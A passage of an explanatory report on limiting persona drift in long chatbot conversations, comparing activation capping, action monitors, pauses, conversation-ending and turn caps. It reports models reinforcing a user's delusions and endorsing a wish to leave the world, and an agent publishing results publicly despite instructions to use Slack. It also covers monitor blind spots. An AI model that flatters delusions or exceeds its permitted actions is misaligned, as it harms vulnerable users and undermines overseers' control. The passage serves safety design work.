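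The researchers measured the positions of 912,000 replies, some in the model's normal character and some in roles it was playing, and set τ at the 25th percentile. This was close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so the method probably adjusts many harmless replies slightly. They applied the method at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

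Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that combined a manipulative persona with a harmful question. Scores did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a good result if it holds up, but the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

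The prompts were also deliberate attacks rather than long conversations. The evidence on drift comes from a few replayed conversations, in which the researchers sent the same user messages again with capping turned on. In one, Qwen's original replies praised a user's theories about AI consciousness even as the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped replies were more cautious and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama's original reply endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped reply identified a sign of serious distress. Because the user messages were fixed, the replays can't show whether a real person would have calmed down, argued or left.

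The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents another developer's model can't add it. Lu and colleagues tested it only on open-weight, non-frontier models that did not reason before answering, and they consider its use in real products an open challenge. None of the four benchmarks covered fiction or role-play, where users often want the model to leave its usual character. The method would presumably miss a reply that encourages a false belief while sounding like a normal assistant.

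The same measurement could be used to monitor a conversation without having a second model read the text. A sustained move away from the assistant end of the axis could trigger a reminder or a closer check. But position on the axis is only loosely related to harm, so an alert based on it alone would be unreliable.

### Pausing or ending a conversation

Some failures become visible only over several steps, each of which can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that works on its own for hours or longer. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. In one case, it published results on a public code-sharing site although it had been told to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI suspended access and, to catch such failures, built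 a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions.

The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the missed ones low severity but gave no detection or false-alarm rates. It said the first version was deliberately conservative and that it had since adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which kept the model's behavior on track for longer.

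A pause does less damage than a reset when the alarm is false, because it preserves the context and unfinished work. But it relies on the user to judge whether to continue. An engineer whose model has exceeded its permissions has good reason to stop it, whereas someone who believes that a chatbot loves him will probably click to continue. A chat service would need a stronger response for users like him, such as involving a trained person.

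Anthropic lets the model decide to end a conversation in a few cases. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude can do this as a last resort when a user persists with abusive or harmful requests after several failed attempts to redirect the exchange, and also when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs Claude not to end conversations with people who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This avoids the worst problem with a hard cap, which is that it could cut these people off.

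Anthropic developed the feature that lets a model end a conversation mainly because it was uncertain whether models have welfare, not to remedy drift. The feature responds to the user's conduct and relies on the model's judgment. A model that has spent hours agreeing with a delusion is unlikely to recognize that the conversation should end. The user can also start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there with the preceding text intact, so ending the conversation this way can be a weaker reset than a turn cap.

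The feature also seems to activate rarely, as Anthropic intended. A reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger it, and the model kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). One attempt isn't enough to judge how well the feature works in serious cases.

A model can also become stricter without ending the conversation. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who compares published versions of Claude's instructions, the Opus 4.7 version requires that once Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, it treat every later request in that conversation with extreme caution. A turn cap would work against this rule, because a reset deletes the refusal.

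### Advantages of a simple cap

A company can introduce a cap within days, as Microsoft did, and it costs almost nothing to run. A cap requires no classifier and no surveillance of what people write. Users can learn the limit in advance, and an outsider can check it by opening a chat and counting the turns. Checking a monitor requires labeled conversations, and the tests must be repeated because a new model may fail in new ways.

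A cap can interrupt fewer people than a monitor. Suppose that 1 million conversations include 1,000 that will go wrong, and that 50,000 reach turn 20. A monitor with the error rates that Li and colleagues measured would raise false alarms in about 190,000 conversations, nearly four times as many as a 20-turn cap could interrupt. The monitor would also flag about 760 of the 1,000 bad conversations, while the cap would do nothing about failures before turn 20. Ordinary conversations would probably set off fewer alerts than conversations full of hostile challenges. False alarms also matter much less if the monitor triggers a hidden reminder instead of ending the conversation.

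The best argument for a cap may be that it also limits drift that a monitor can't recognize. In the earlier example, a model has a 0.1 percent chance per turn of entering a bad state and then stays there. Suppose a monitor recognizes one in five of the bad replies and resets the conversation each time. The last column of the table assumes that half of the bad states are ones the monitor never recognizes.

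| Control over 100 turns | Expected bad replies, all kinds detectable | Expected bad replies, half of the bad states undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Cap of 10 turns | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Monitor | 0.48 | 2.7 |
| Monitor and cap of 10 turns | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Even a weak monitor slightly outperforms the cap if it has some chance of catching each kind of failure. If the monitor has a serious blind spot, the cap does much better, because it ends bad states that nobody has noticed. The example ignores false alarms and assumes that every reset works. It also uses a very short cap, and a longer one would help less.

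### Combined designs

A company could use the turn count to decide when to check a conversation instead of when to end it. At turn 20, a separate model would look for signs of drift and let most conversations continue. With a false-alarm rate of 19 percent, this would interrupt about 9,500 of the 50,000 long conversations in the example. The other 950,000 conversations would go unread, which reduces both computing and the loss of privacy. The check could not prevent failures before turn 20. The company would also have to repeat it, since a conversation that looks fine at turn 20 may go wrong at turn 40.

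The response could depend on how serious the signs of drift are. A hidden reminder is reasonable on weak evidence because an unnecessary one does little harm. Offering to start a new chat needs stronger evidence, and forcing the chat to end needs stronger evidence still. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that the check should also identify what has gone wrong, since an instruction about the specific lapse worked much better than a general reminder.

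An assistant could also automate the consolidation that Laban and colleagues suggest by offering a summary and a restart at a set turn. A separate model would write the summary, because it is less likely to carry over the drift. It would list the user's goals, the decisions made so far and the unfinished work, and the user could correct the list before it is used to start a new context. The new context should also keep warning signs from the earlier conversation, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. Users could decline the offer, and those who most need a restart may be the most likely to do so.

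A company could also cap conversations only on some subjects or for some users. If it runs a companion app and a coding tool, it can apply the cap only in the companion app, without classifying any messages. This is harder in a general assistant, where the same person may ask about a spreadsheet and then about a divorce. The company would need a classifier for subjects, although recognizing that a conversation is about a divorce is presumably easier than recognizing that the assistant has drifted. The turn count could then start when the sensitive subject comes up, so that 30 turns of spreadsheet work don't use up the limit.

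To set limits for particular users, a service needs information about them. It can apply stricter limits to minors if it knows or can estimate their ages, but mistakes will restrict some adults and miss some teenagers. Identifying adults who are vulnerable to delusions would be far more intrusive, and many of them, like Allan Brooks, have no psychiatric history to find. Voluntary limits would not require the service to identify these users. Users could choose a cap while they are well and agree to a delay before they can remove it, though this would help only people who expect to need it.
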